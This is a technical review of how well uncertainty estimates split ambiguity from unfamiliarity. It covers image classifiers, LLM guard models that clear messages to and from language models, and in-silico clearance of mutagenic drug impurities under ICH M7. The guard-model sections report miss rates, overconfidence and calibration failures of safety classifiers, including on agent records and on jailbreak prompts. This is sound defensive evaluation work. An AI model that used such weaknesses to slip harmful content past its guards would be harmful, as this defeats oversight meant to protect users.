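The ImageNet ensemble's epistemic estimate passes both of its tests, a better result than the correlations of Mucsányi and colleagues suggest. The aleatoric estimate fails in every column. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble trained from scratch, the aleatoric estimate fell as the training data shrank, probably because a network with few examples memorizes them and becomes too confident. A low aleatoric estimate for a compound of a type that is scarce in the training data is therefore poor evidence that compounds of that type are unambiguous.

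In the pretrained ensemble, both estimates mostly followed the error rate, whatever caused the errors. This may partly explain the high correlations on ImageNet, since Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks there.

Toure and Stephens reached the same conclusion about pretraining with a different measure. They replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels at random and divided the percentage change in the epistemic estimate by the percentage change in the aleatoric one. Ideally this ratio is 0. Its absolute value stayed below 0.05 for their main type of network when they trained the whole network, but the ratio was between 0.74 and 1.97 when they kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a new output layer. Since Roschewitz and colleagues found that pretraining improves calibration, a developer may have to choose between better-calibrated probabilities and a more meaningful split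 between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

UDE ignores the size of a change. If the aleatoric estimate rises from 0.300 to 0.303 nats in perfect step with the error rate, r₄ is 1, just as it would be if the estimate had doubled. Toure and Stephens's ratio does reflect size. Both measures average over a whole test set, so neither shows whether the split is right for a particular compound.

### From simulated to real images

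Randomly swapped labels are a simple form of ambiguity. *ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested whether results from simulated data carry over to real images. It used segmentation networks, which label every point in an image, for instance as part of a lung nodule or not.

The simulated images showed spheres and cubes. Blurred edges and three simulated labellers made them ambiguous, while changes in color, shape or position made them unfamiliar. The lung scans were ambiguous because four people had outlined each nodule differently. The unfamiliar nodules were of a kind left out of training, which was malignant nodules in one test and nodules without texture in another. For street scenes, the networks trained on computer-game images with some labels flipped at random, and the unfamiliar images were photographs of real streets.

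| Does the estimate respond? | Ideal | Simulated shapes | Lung scans | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate to ambiguity | yes | yes | partly | partly |
| Epistemic estimate to ambiguity | no | no | often | no |
| Epistemic estimate to unfamiliar images | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Aleatoric estimate to unfamiliar images | no | depends on the data | partly | mostly not |

Only the lung scans combined real images with real disagreement between labellers, and the separation was weakest there. The labellers mostly disagreed about the edges of nodules, and the epistemic estimate often rose in the same places. Still, Kahl and colleagues found that the epistemic estimate detected unfamiliar images better than the aleatoric estimate or total uncertainty on every dataset. Its advantage grew with how ambiguous the familiar images were, because ambiguity raises the other two measures.

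They also found that other researchers had mislabelled test-time augmentation, which gives a network slightly altered copies of the same image and measures how much the predictions vary. Two widely cited papers had assumed that this variation captures aleatoric uncertainty and a third had assumed the opposite, but none had tested this. In these experiments, the variation behaved much like an ensemble's epistemic estimate.

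For segmentation, developers also have to combine thousands of point-by-point scores into one score for the image. In one of the lung tests, the method of combining them greatly affected the results, so the findings may not carry over directly to a classifier that classifies each scan as a whole.

### Estimates that shrink as models grow

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, observed that epistemic estimates collapsed in large models, and sometimes also when there was little training data, which is when they should be highest. The collapse in large models is surprising because a larger network can represent more possible links between structure and hazard, so one would expect large networks to disagree more than small ones trained on the same data.

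*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) suggests a possible explanation, that a wide network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. Suppose half of a large group of small networks give a compound a hazard probability of 10% and the other half give it 90%. The epistemic estimate is then 0.368 nats. Now suppose each member of the ensemble is the average of ten such networks, picked at random. Most members predict something fairly close to 50%, and the epistemic estimate falls to about 0.03 nats. The training data and the average prediction are unchanged, but nearly all the doubt now looks like ambiguity. As a first step towards a remedy, Kirsch also tried to recover the smaller networks hidden in a large one.

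*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the collapse is arithmetic. If five models each choose between two classes with complete certainty, the aleatoric estimate is zero, and the total uncertainty is 0 nats when all five agree, 0.500 when one disagrees and 0.673 when two disagree. A total between these values requires at least one model to be less than certain. The aleatoric estimate is the average of the five models' entropies, so each uncertain model adds at most a fifth of log(2), or 0.139 nats.

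With N models, only some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic estimates are possible when the aleatoric estimate is below log(2)/N, which is 0.139 nats for five models. Christensen and colleagues prove the exact boundary of these combinations for two classes. For more classes, the boundary is a conjecture that agrees with their simulations.

The restriction matters for clearing because a case with a low hazard probability has little total uncertainty to divide. A compound with an average hazard probability of 0.5%, the earlier threshold, has a total uncertainty of 0.0315 nats regardless of how the models arrive at that average. The epistemic part is largest if one model accounts for all the risk and the others predict zero, as in the table.

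| Models | Prediction of the dissenting model | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.0234 | 0.0081 | 26% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.0163 | 0.0152 | 48% |
| 50 | 25% | 0.0112 | 0.0202 | 64% |
| 200 | 100% | 0 | 0.0315 | 100% |

With five models, the split attributes at least 74% of the uncertainty about this compound to ambiguity, and the share is even higher for compounds with lower hazard probabilities. A rule that refers compounds whose uncertainty is mostly epistemic would therefore never stop a five-model ensemble from clearing a compound. The spread of the predictions still shows that one model's prediction differs from the others, so it makes more sense to check the highest of the five predictions than the epistemic share.

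Christensen and colleagues tested this with trained image classifiers of 4 to 41 million parameters, leaving three classes out of training to serve as OOD inputs. Adding more networks to the ensemble improved OOD detection and increased the epistemic share. Some of that increase is a measurement effect, because a small ensemble underestimates the spread of the predictions it samples from. With a correction for this, the average epistemic estimate stayed mostly flat as networks were added.

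As the networks grew, both estimates fell and the epistemic share dropped to about 20% for the largest, but accuracy and OOD detection improved. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an estimate can shrink for every input and still rank the unfamiliar ones higher. Fellaji and Pennerath, however, think the collapse undermines the use of epistemic estimates altogether. The danger is clearest for fixed limits. If a laboratory replaced its network with a larger one and kept a rule such as "refer if the epistemic estimate is above 0.1", it would probably refer fewer compounds without having learned anything new about them.

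In Christensen and colleagues' OOD tests, the aleatoric estimate often did better than the epistemic one. The boundary alone does not explain this result, and they do not claim that the boundary is the only cause of the collapse.

### Foreign inputs

A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that it therefore often lacks the information to recognize inputs from outside those classes. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped heavily.

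To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each foreign collection on the features of four networks trained on ImageNet. They used the true labels "familiar" and "foreign", which no real detector would have. On the harder collections, the classifier still misclassified some new images. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the AUROC was below 95% on a collection of classes missing from ImageNet.

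Li and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call this remaining error irreducible for any method based on the features, because their detector could only draw a straight boundary through the features of the network's last layers. A more flexible detector, or one with access to earlier layers, might find differences that this one missed. It would still need examples of the foreign inputs, and a laboratory has no examples of a structure it has not yet encountered.

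Many features also carry no information about whether an input is foreign and only add noise to the distance. Keeping just the most useful ones raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one foreign collection made others harder to detect, so nobody could choose them in advance.

Scores based on the class probabilities or raw class scores measure doubt about the label, which makes them poor at detecting foreign images. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, they accepted over 60% of foreign images, averaged over 14 networks. They were also poor at telling foreign images from ambiguous ImageNet photographs, which have high label uncertainty because they show objects from several classes. The AUROC for this task was only about 0.6.

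Epistemic estimates do not solve this, because they fall as familiar data accumulate, whether or not foreign inputs exist. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained the last layer of a network to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and modeled the uncertainty about that layer's parameters. OOD detection got worse as they added training data. A laboratory that tests thousands more common solvents could therefore become worse at noticing a new structure. This fits Young's proof that ordinary data may provide no information about untested compounds.

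Adding an "unknown" class helps only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknown class. It recognized bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters or mice. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on a broad set of outliers improved detection on most collections of new classes, but it reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, which a clearing classifier should ideally still recognize.

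### A trained class among the foreign ones

A poor result can also come from a faulty test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector that was supposed to flag memos as foreign in a collection of documents. But the network had trained on memos, and the detector's sample of familiar documents also contained them, so the test counted it as an error when the detector correctly treated memos as familiar. When Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC for the same class rose to 0.911.

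The mistake is tempting because a class that resembles the others is a demanding test. Balachandran proposes a way to detect it without retraining. If a classifier given the labels can separate the foreign class almost perfectly, while detectors without labels do badly, the class has probably leaked into the familiar data. In a controlled trial, this check detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and gave one false alarm in 32 clean tests.

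Balachandran then applied the check to 24 standard pairings of a trained network with a foreign collection. These pairings use the same kinds of image collections as OpenOOD, a 2022 benchmark suite that separates "near" foreign inputs, which resemble the training classes, from "far" ones. The check flagged only one pairing, which was difficult but had no leak. The flaw therefore came from how one test was built and does not cast doubt on the standard tests. Published benchmarks do contain a different kind of contamination. As Balachandran notes, Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 2023 that more than half the images in some foreign test sets for ImageNet showed objects from ImageNet's own classes.

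The audit also reports recent benchmark results for simple detectors. The better of two distance-based scores had an AUROC between 0.75 and 1.00 on far collections, such as textures and house numbers. It reached only 0.635 on the hardest near pairing, in which the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 was the foreign collection. Another near collection shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so flagging its images as foreign, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.80, is of questionable value if the classifier labels most of them correctly.

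When Balachandran left messages about Macintosh hardware out of a text classifier's training data, detectors without labels had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60, while a classifier with labels reached 0.88. Li and colleagues found the same gap for images. The features contain information that separates the Macintosh messages from familiar text, but a detector can't learn which information that is from familiar text alone.

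### Useful scores that do not separate the kinds

A score can show which verdicts are likely to be wrong without identifying the source of the doubt. Mucsányi and colleagues had their networks decline the most uncertain ImageNet images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all levels of coverage. This average exceeded 91% for every method except the Mahalanobis distance. If images were declined in random order, it would equal the network's overall accuracy, about 78.5% for an ordinary network. Most of the more elaborate methods ranked errors only about as well as the plain probabilities of an ordinary network.

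The scores also remained useful for ranking answers under shift, although a fixed threshold can still let more errors through. As Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted the images more severely, accuracy fell below 25%, but the scores separated right from wrong answers almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, however, this separation deteriorated along with the accuracy. The methods' relative performance differed substantially between the two image collections on nine of the thirteen tasks they examined, so a developer should test a score on data like the classifier's own.

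Two separate scores may also work where the entropy split fails. Mucsányi and colleagues paired the Mahalanobis distance with an ordinary network's uncertainty and found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between them. The distance was unrelated to human disagreement but best at detecting corrupted images. However, they had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. Weiss and colleagues' results support the same pairing more directly, because entropy did best on ambiguous images and the distance did well on the three other kinds. Li and colleagues added a distance to a confidence score, which helped on some foreign collections but not on others.

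Some tasks do favor a particular kind of estimate. Kahl and colleagues found that the aleatoric estimate best matched disagreement between labellers, the epistemic estimate was best for OOD detection, and total uncertainty was best calibrated. For finding images the network had segmented badly, the epistemic estimate did best on lung scans and the aleatoric one did best on street scenes, where the flipped labels had made large areas ambiguous.

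Toure and Stephens's per-class score is designed for tasks such as clearing cases, where some errors are worse than others. They tested it on retinal photographs from people with diabetes, using four severity grades, the highest two of which require treatment. The networks referred the 20% of cases with the highest scores. Among the remaining cases that required treatment, the networks graded 40.1% as safe when they used entropy to choose referrals, 33.9% when they used mutual information and 30.2% when they used the epistemic score for the highest two grades.

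When they produced the predictions with dropout instead, a different score did best, one that rises when the predictions shift probability between a safe and a serious grade. Toure and Stephens conclude that how the predictions are produced matters at least as much as the formula used to score them. With the original networks, even the best score left almost a third of the unreferred serious cases graded as safe, which would be far too many for a system that clears scans without a second look.

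## Tests of classifiers that clear text for language models

Guard models receive a wider range of inputs than the image classifiers in these experiments, because users can type anything. A guard model judges whether a message to or from a language model is safe, and the system delivers the messages it clears without further checks. Most guard models are language models that their developers have trained further on labelled conversations. Some judge users' prompts, some judge the language model's answers, and some judge both.

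### Reading a confidence from a guard model

A language model writes in small units called tokens, usually words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a raw score. A guard model writes its verdict in the same way, often as the token "safe" or "unsafe". To get a probability, researchers keep only the raw scores of these two tokens, s for "safe" and u for "unsafe":

probability of "unsafe" = e^u / (e^s + e^u)

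If s is 5 and u is 2, the probability of "unsafe" is 4.7%.

Some providers hide the token scores, but developers can still prompt the model for a confidence rating, for example from 1 to 10. *CorrectGuard* (2026) addresses the related problem of estimating, from outside the guard, whether its verdict is correct.

Either way, the result is one number per message, which is not enough for the entropy split.

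### Early evidence of overconfidence

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. The average ECE ranged from 0.144 to 0.285 for prompts and from 0.114 to 0.280 for answers. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. On prompts written to defeat a language model's safeguards, a guard called WildGuard classified well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its ECE was 0.349. (F1 combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

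Liu and colleagues also gave the guards a prompt that contained only a space. WildGuard assigned "safe" a probability of 99.5%, and the original Llama Guard assigned it 75.5%. One remedy, contextual calibration, divides a guard's probabilities by those it gives for such an empty input and rescales them. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guards, but raised WildGuard's from 0.144 to 0.241. Temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen on one dataset and applied to the others, lowered the average ECE on prompts by at most 0.022.

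### General models and guard models on the same texts

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compares six general-purpose language models with four guard models. The test uses about 1,400 texts, roughly half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. Hu left one benchmark, on everyday moral judgments, out of the comparison with the guard models because they are not meant to make such judgments.

The last column of the table is calculated from Hu's error rates and shows the false clearance rate if 5% of all messages were harmful.

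| Model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | ECE | False clearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models (mean) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 1.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 1.9% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.7% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 2.7% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 1.1% |

All four guards raise fewer false alarms and are better calibrated than the average general model, but two of them miss far more harmful texts. If 500 of 10,000 messages were harmful, ShieldGemma would clear 251 of the harmful ones and WildGuard about 55. The results for WildGuard and Aegis may look better than they should, because both guards' training data overlap with one of the benchmarks.

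The general models differ even more. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless texts and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. OLMo still had the lowest overall ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking, at 0.127, but its ECE was 0.063 on harmless texts and 0.310 on harmful ones. A developer who chose a model by overall ECE would therefore have picked the one that cleared the most harmful texts.

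Hu then tested the effect of sending the least confident half of the verdicts to a person. Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17.3% on all texts to 8.4% on the remaining half, but OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%. These rates include needless flags as well as misses.

For all six general models, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the token probability, but the token probability was better at ranking errors. A system that only has to choose which texts to refer should therefore use the token probability where it is available.

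Temperature scaling reduced the general models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, much more than Liu and colleagues found for guards. Hu chose each temperature on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, so the test texts came from the same benchmarks. Developers may see a gain closer to Liu and colleagues' smaller one when messages differ from those used to choose the temperature.

### Asking which label explains the text better

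Most guards learn to predict a single verdict token, which may teach them to react to a few suspicious words. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trained a guard called LLaDA-Guard to work the other way round. It hides some of the tokens in a message and measures how well it can fill them in, first on the assumption that the message is safe and then on the assumption that it is unsafe. The score is

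score = log p(text given "unsafe") − log p(text given "safe")

and the probability of "unsafe" is 1 / (1 + e^−score). A score of 2 gives 88%.

LLaDA-Guard had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0875 across seven datasets, the lowest of 13 guards. Llama Guard 3 was next at 0.0951, followed by WildGuard at 0.1091. The largest Qwen3Guard model had an average of 0.1384. LLaDA-Guard's ECE ranged from 0.019 to 0.160 across the datasets, so the choice of data matters more than its small lead over Llama Guard 3.

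Lek and colleagues also counted wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence. These include false alarms as well as the false clearances that are least likely to reach a reviewer. LLaDA-Guard made few of these errors. Qwen3Guard made substantially more, although it was the best at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones.

The probability formula assumes that safe and unsafe messages are equally common. Suppose it gives a message a 10% probability of being unsafe, or odds of 1 to 9. If only 5% of messages are harmful, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by 1/19, and the probability falls to about 0.6%. A laboratory or company using the uncorrected figure would refer many messages needlessly. The same correction applies to any guard calibrated on a test set with an unrealistic share of harmful texts.

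In another test, Lek and colleagues attached the same 250 safe answers to harmless prompts and then to harmful ones, and instructed the guards to classify only the answer. With the harmful prompts, the share of answers labelled unsafe rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. Liu and colleagues had similarly found that Llama Guard models often labelled an empty answer unsafe if the prompt was harmful. These errors cause needless referrals, but it would be more dangerous for a guard to clear a harmful answer because its prompt looked innocent.

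### The risk of an unfinished answer

A system can save time by stopping a harmful answer early, but the first few words may not determine how it ends. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that an unfinished answer will turn out unsafe. They had the language model write 16 continuations of each beginning and a judge model label the finished answers. If four of the 16 are unsafe, the estimated risk is 25%. They then trained a guard to predict this figure from the prompt and the probabilities of the candidate tokens at each step, so that it does not have to generate continuations once deployed.

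This is aleatoric uncertainty, and it is unusually easy to measure because a language model can continue the same answer as many times as needed. ProbGuard does not report a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

After ten tokens, ProbGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.037 across three language models and three datasets, compared with 0.131 for the next best method. Huang and colleagues report that ProbGuard had the best calibration in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but in one of them ShieldHead had a lower ECE (0.094 compared with 0.099). The comparison favors ProbGuard because it was trained to predict the same kind of sampled risk that the test measured, while most of the other guards were trained to judge existing text.

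Sixteen continuations are also too few to measure a small risk for a single answer. If the true risk is 10%, there is a 19% chance that all 16 are safe. Training on many answers averages out some of this noise. But to check a clearing threshold of 0.5%, a developer would need far more continuations per answer, or would need to pool many answers with similar predicted risks.

### Disputed labels and different policies

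For finished texts, the closest counterpart to the disputed compound is a message that people label differently. Sometimes they apply the same rules and still disagree about a borderline joke. Other times they follow different policies, and one company permits a message that another forbids. If the guard does not receive the policy, the second kind of disagreement is also aleatoric. Adding the policy to the input could remove it, much as purity records could resolve the dispute about the compound.

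Benchmarks often leave out disputed texts. People rated the texts in ToxiGen, one of Hu's seven benchmarks, on a scale from 1 to 5, and Hu dropped those rated 3. Lek and colleagues used a collection of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito", and excluded the prompts that its makers had marked as controversial. These exclusions make the labels more reliable, but the results then provide little evidence about classifiers' confidence on disputed texts.

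Hu checked the labels by having two language models relabel 150 texts. The models' agreement with the original labels was high overall, with Cohen's kappas of 0.89 and 0.87 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). On texts from the Aegis benchmark, the kappas were only 0.68 and 0.61, but the two models agreed with each other at 0.91. This suggests that they applied a different standard from the original labels, because they would also have disagreed with each other if they had been guessing at unclear texts. The check included only 25 texts from each benchmark, and agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people.

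Huang and colleagues found a similar gap when three large language models judged answers that Huang's dataset labels as safe. The models called between 39% and 49% of these answers unsafe, while the judge model that Huang and colleagues trained called only 6% unsafe. ProbGuard's calibration is therefore relative to that judge's standard, and a company with a stricter policy would have to measure it again.

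Policies also affect the guards themselves. Hu notes that ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains many of its misses. It may give a harmful message a low probability of harm because the policy doesn't cover that type, and greater confidence in the verdict would not make the message safe. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialized fields, describes two versions of Aegis-Guard, "Defensive" and "Permissive", which have the same base model and training dataset. When Liu and colleagues tested them with an empty prompt, the Defensive version gave a 29% probability of "safe" and the Permissive version gave 53%.

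Qwen3Guard comes closest to reporting such cases separately, because it has a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or policy. But this label doesn't show how often people would disagree about a text. To estimate that, developers would need several independent labels for each text, as in the earlier test of higher-order calibration.

### Rare topics

A message about a specialized subject that appears only a few times in the training data corresponds to the scarce compound. None of the guards in these tests produced an epistemic estimate for such messages. Hu measured how often five answers sampled from the same general model agreed, but this agreement mainly reflects the probabilities the model already gives its possible answers. It was also worse than the token probability at ranking errors for all six models.

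Developers could train several guards on the same labels and apply the entropy split. Combining existing guards would be less informative, because ShieldGemma and WildGuard may disagree about a message even when each has learned its own policy well.

Epistemic uncertainty might also be estimated by asking a model the same question in different forms and measuring how much its answers vary, as Kahl and colleagues did with altered copies of an image. In tests of four general models on three benchmarks, Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". In four of the 12 combinations, a model that had mostly flagged too much began to flag too little, or the reverse. On one benchmark, Gemma's miss rate rose from 12% to 30%. However, some of the variation between equivalent questions would only reflect a bias toward the first option.

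### Unfamiliar formats

Guards increasingly have to judge agent records, which list the steps that a language model took with tools such as a browser or a database. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on a collection of these records and on two benchmarks that supply their own safety policies. Every existing public guard they tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.30 on at least one of the three test sets.

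The smallest Qwen3Guard model had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.02 and 0.09 on ordinary prompts and answers, but 0.49 on the agent records, where its F1 score was 10%. PolicyGuard, which specializes in policy violations, had an ECE of 0.15 on one policy benchmark and 0.45 on agent records. Supplying a policy may remove ambiguity, but it also makes the input unfamiliar to a guard that has never learned to use one.

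ECEs from different papers are hard to compare even when the guard and the dataset have the same name. Pham and colleagues report an ECE of 0.045 for this Qwen3Guard model on OpenAI's moderation dataset, while Lek and colleagues report 0.288. Lek and colleagues used the model's "strict" mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, and this may explain part of the difference.

To make a guard more reliable across formats, Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 safety cases as conversations and agent records, which they used alongside the original prompts and answers. During training, they compared the guard's confidence in one version with the average probability it gave the correct label in the others, and penalized overconfidence more than underconfidence. The guard, built on the small Qwen3Guard model, had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.06 and 0.10 on the three benchmarks,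 compared with 0.12 to 0.22 for temperature scaling.

When Pham and colleagues let the guard defer doubtful cases, it still classified 73% to 78% of cases. Without the calibration step, it classified 34% to 42%, though its F1 score on those cases was higher. The agent records in the test used a new layout, but the guard had trained on other agent records, so the result does not show how it would handle a new type of input. The disagreement between the guard's outputs on different versions of a case could also serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but the training uses it only to adjust a single confidence score.

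### A novelty score for text

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) use a novelty score as the guard itself. They use three existing language networks to convert each text into lists of numbers, then compare it with its nearest neighbours among about 40,000 safe examples. The guard flags texts that fit poorly with these examples and needs no harmful text for training.

The results depend heavily on the kind of harm. At the threshold that caught 95% of the texts in one collection of offensive posts, the better version flagged 2% of safe texts, compared with 52% for the next best system. But a harmful request can look entirely typical if it is short and well written. On XSTest, whose harmful prompts closely resemble harmless ones, the two versions flagged 81% and 88% of safe texts.

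Ganguly and colleagues also report nearly the same performance in 14 languages after training on English alone, with an AUROC of about 0.98 on one multilingual benchmark. But the harmful texts came from that benchmark, and the safe ones came from a separate collection like the training data. A score that flagged everything not written in English would do just as well in 13 of the 14 languages. Language is not the whole explanation, because the result in English was equally good, but the test does not establish whether the guard would clear a harmless message in German.

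Because this guard treats novelty as harm, it gives an unfamiliar but harmless message the same verdict as a dangerous one. A system could instead combine the novelty score with an ordinary guard's hazard probability, as in the straight-line rule. Its developers would then need harmless and harmful messages from each new language or format to set the threshold.

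## Drug impurities: records from a field that flags cases outside a model's domain

Developers of guard models mostly lack labels for unfamiliar inputs, but such labels exist for drug impurities. Drug companies have tested thousands of compounds in the laboratory, including many that prediction software flags as outside its domain, so their records show how often a flagged compound is hazardous.

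### Clearing an impurity without a laboratory test

Synthetic drugs contain traces of other chemicals, such as leftover reagents and breakdown products. Some are mutagenic, meaning they damage DNA and may cause cancer. The standard laboratory check is the Ames test, which detects mutations in bacteria. But many impurities are unstable or present only in tiny amounts, and Honma (2025) notes in *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* that obtaining enough for a test is often difficult or impossible.

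Regulators therefore accept predictions based on chemical structure. The rules are in M7, a guideline adopted in 2014 by ICH, an international council that harmonizes drug regulation. Under the latest revision, *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), a company first searches for existing test results and, if there are none, runs two models that work in different ways. The rule-based model contains structural alerts, groups of atoms that chemists associate with DNA damage. The statistical model learns from the results of past Ames tests.

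If neither model finds an alert, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without testing it, so the two models together act as a classifier that clears cases as safe. If either model finds an alert, the company can run an Ames test or keep the impurity below a limit, usually 1.5 micrograms a day for a drug taken for more than ten years. ICH associates this amount with a theoretical lifetime cancer risk of less than 1 in 100,000 and stresses that the real risk is probably much lower.

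If a mutagen is falsely cleared, the dose limit for mutagens no longer applies to it. According to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023), an impurity with two negative predictions needs no further genetic testing at doses of up to 1 milligram a day, which is more than 600 times the limit for a mutagen.

### Four outputs and three kinds of uncertainty

Models used under M7 should follow five OECD principles. They need a defined endpoint (here the Ames test), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, evidence of their accuracy and, if possible, an explanation in terms of chemical mechanisms. The third principle requires developers to describe how they decide whether a chemical is inside the model's domain. As EMA explains, the model should also warn users when it has too little information for a reliable prediction. The possible outputs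 are therefore positive, negative, indeterminate and out-of-domain.

The last two correspond only loosely to ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) attributes indeterminate predictions to conflicting evidence. This resembles aleatoric uncertainty, as with the disputed compound, but the uncertainty is epistemic if the evidence conflicts because chemists do not fully understand how neighboring atoms affect a reactive group.

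Software makers also use the terms differently. Foster, Fowkes and colleagues (2020), in *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions*, describe two programs that can both return "equivocal". The term means there is evidence for and against mutagenicity in Derek Nexus, which is rule-based, but that confidence is too low for a verdict in Sarah Nexus, which is statistical.

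A model's domain of applicability is the region in which it reaches a certain reliability, and it varies from model to model. "Out-of-domain" does not mean quite the same as "out-of-distribution", because a rare compound might fall outside the domain even though it comes from the training population. Amberg and colleagues report that adding one or a few related compounds to the training data is often enough to bring an impurity inside the domain.

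Disagreement between the two models is the closest thing to an ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty. However, M7 does not average their predictions, and a single alert stops an automatic clearance.

A negative prediction inside the domain can still be wrong if the compound contains a structure missing from the training data. In one case from Foster and colleagues, Sarah Nexus predicted that a compound was harmless with a confidence of 58%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 75%. The Ames test was positive. The compound contained an N-methylol group, which can release formaldehyde, but no compound in the training data had this group. The model had based its prediction on other, harmless parts of the molecule. Derek Nexus had a rule for the group.

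The rule-based model can't reliably assess a structure that its rules don't cover. For example, *Considerations for the genotoxicity assessment of middle size peptide drugs* describes LUNA18, a drug candidate much larger than the compounds in the usual databases. Neither type of model raised an alert, but LUNA18's backbone was outside the chemical space of Derek's reference compounds. The lack of an alert is therefore weak evidence that the drug is harmless. M7 avoids part of this problem by excluding peptides from its scope.

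### Test results for 15,886 compounds

Amberg and colleagues asked drug companies to run the models on compounds that already had Ames results. The companies returned data on 15,886 compounds, of which 17.25% were mutagenic. Most of the compounds were not in the models' training data. The table shows the share of mutagens for each combination of outputs, followed by the number of compounds.

| Statistical model | Rules: positive | Rules: indeterminate | Rules: negative | Rules: out-of-domain |
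|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 59.7% of 1,253 | 27.7% of 155 | 24.7% of 353 | no cases |
| Indeterminate | 50.6% of 516 | 20.4% of 93 | 23.2% of 668 | no cases |
| Out-of-domain | 36.2% of 296 | 28.2% of 78 | 11.8% of 2,027 | 11.8% of 1,558 |
| Negative | 37.5% of 499 | 11.8% of 314 | 8.1% of 7,978 | no cases |

Of the compounds with two negative predictions, 8.1% were mutagenic. This is less than half the rate in the whole collection, but it amounts to about 646 compounds. Before any expert review, a system that cleared every compound with two negative predictions would have missed 24% of all the mutagens.

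Of the compounds outside both models' domains, 11.8% were mutagenic. The rate was also 11.8% for compounds that were outside only the statistical model's domain and that the rules predicted to be negative. The paper's text gives 11.3% for this second group, a difference of about ten compounds.

When the statistical model gave an indeterminate result and the rules gave a negative one, 23.2% of the compounds were mutagenic, about twice the rate for out-of-domain results. This makes sense because an indeterminate result usually means that some similar compounds were mutagenic, whereas an out-of-domain result may only mean that the model had no similar compounds to learn from.

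Some statistical models calculate a probability even for compounds outside their domain. Amberg and colleagues used this probability to group the 2,027 compounds with negative rule-based predictions. Of the 1,415 with a probability below 0.2, 8.8% were mutagenic, compared with 17.1% of the 339 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. By subtraction, the rate was about 21% among the remaining 273, which had a higher probability or none. The probability was still informative outside the domain, which is a reason to combine it with the out-of-domain flag instead of discarding it.

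### Is 11.8% similar to 8.1%?

Amberg and colleagues conclude that out-of-domain compounds without any alert or other warning are about as likely to be mutagenic as compounds with two negatives. This is generous, since the out-of-domain rate of 11.8% is 46% higher than the 8.1% for two negatives, or 40% higher if the figure in the text is right. Among 1,000 cleared compounds, there would be 118 false clearances instead of 81.

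Chance is unlikely to explain the difference for the compounds with negative rules, where the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2 to 5.2 percentage points if the results are independent. For the subset with a probability below 0.2, the difference is 0.7 points and the interval includes zero. "Similar" therefore fairly describes that subset, but not out-of-domain compounds in general.

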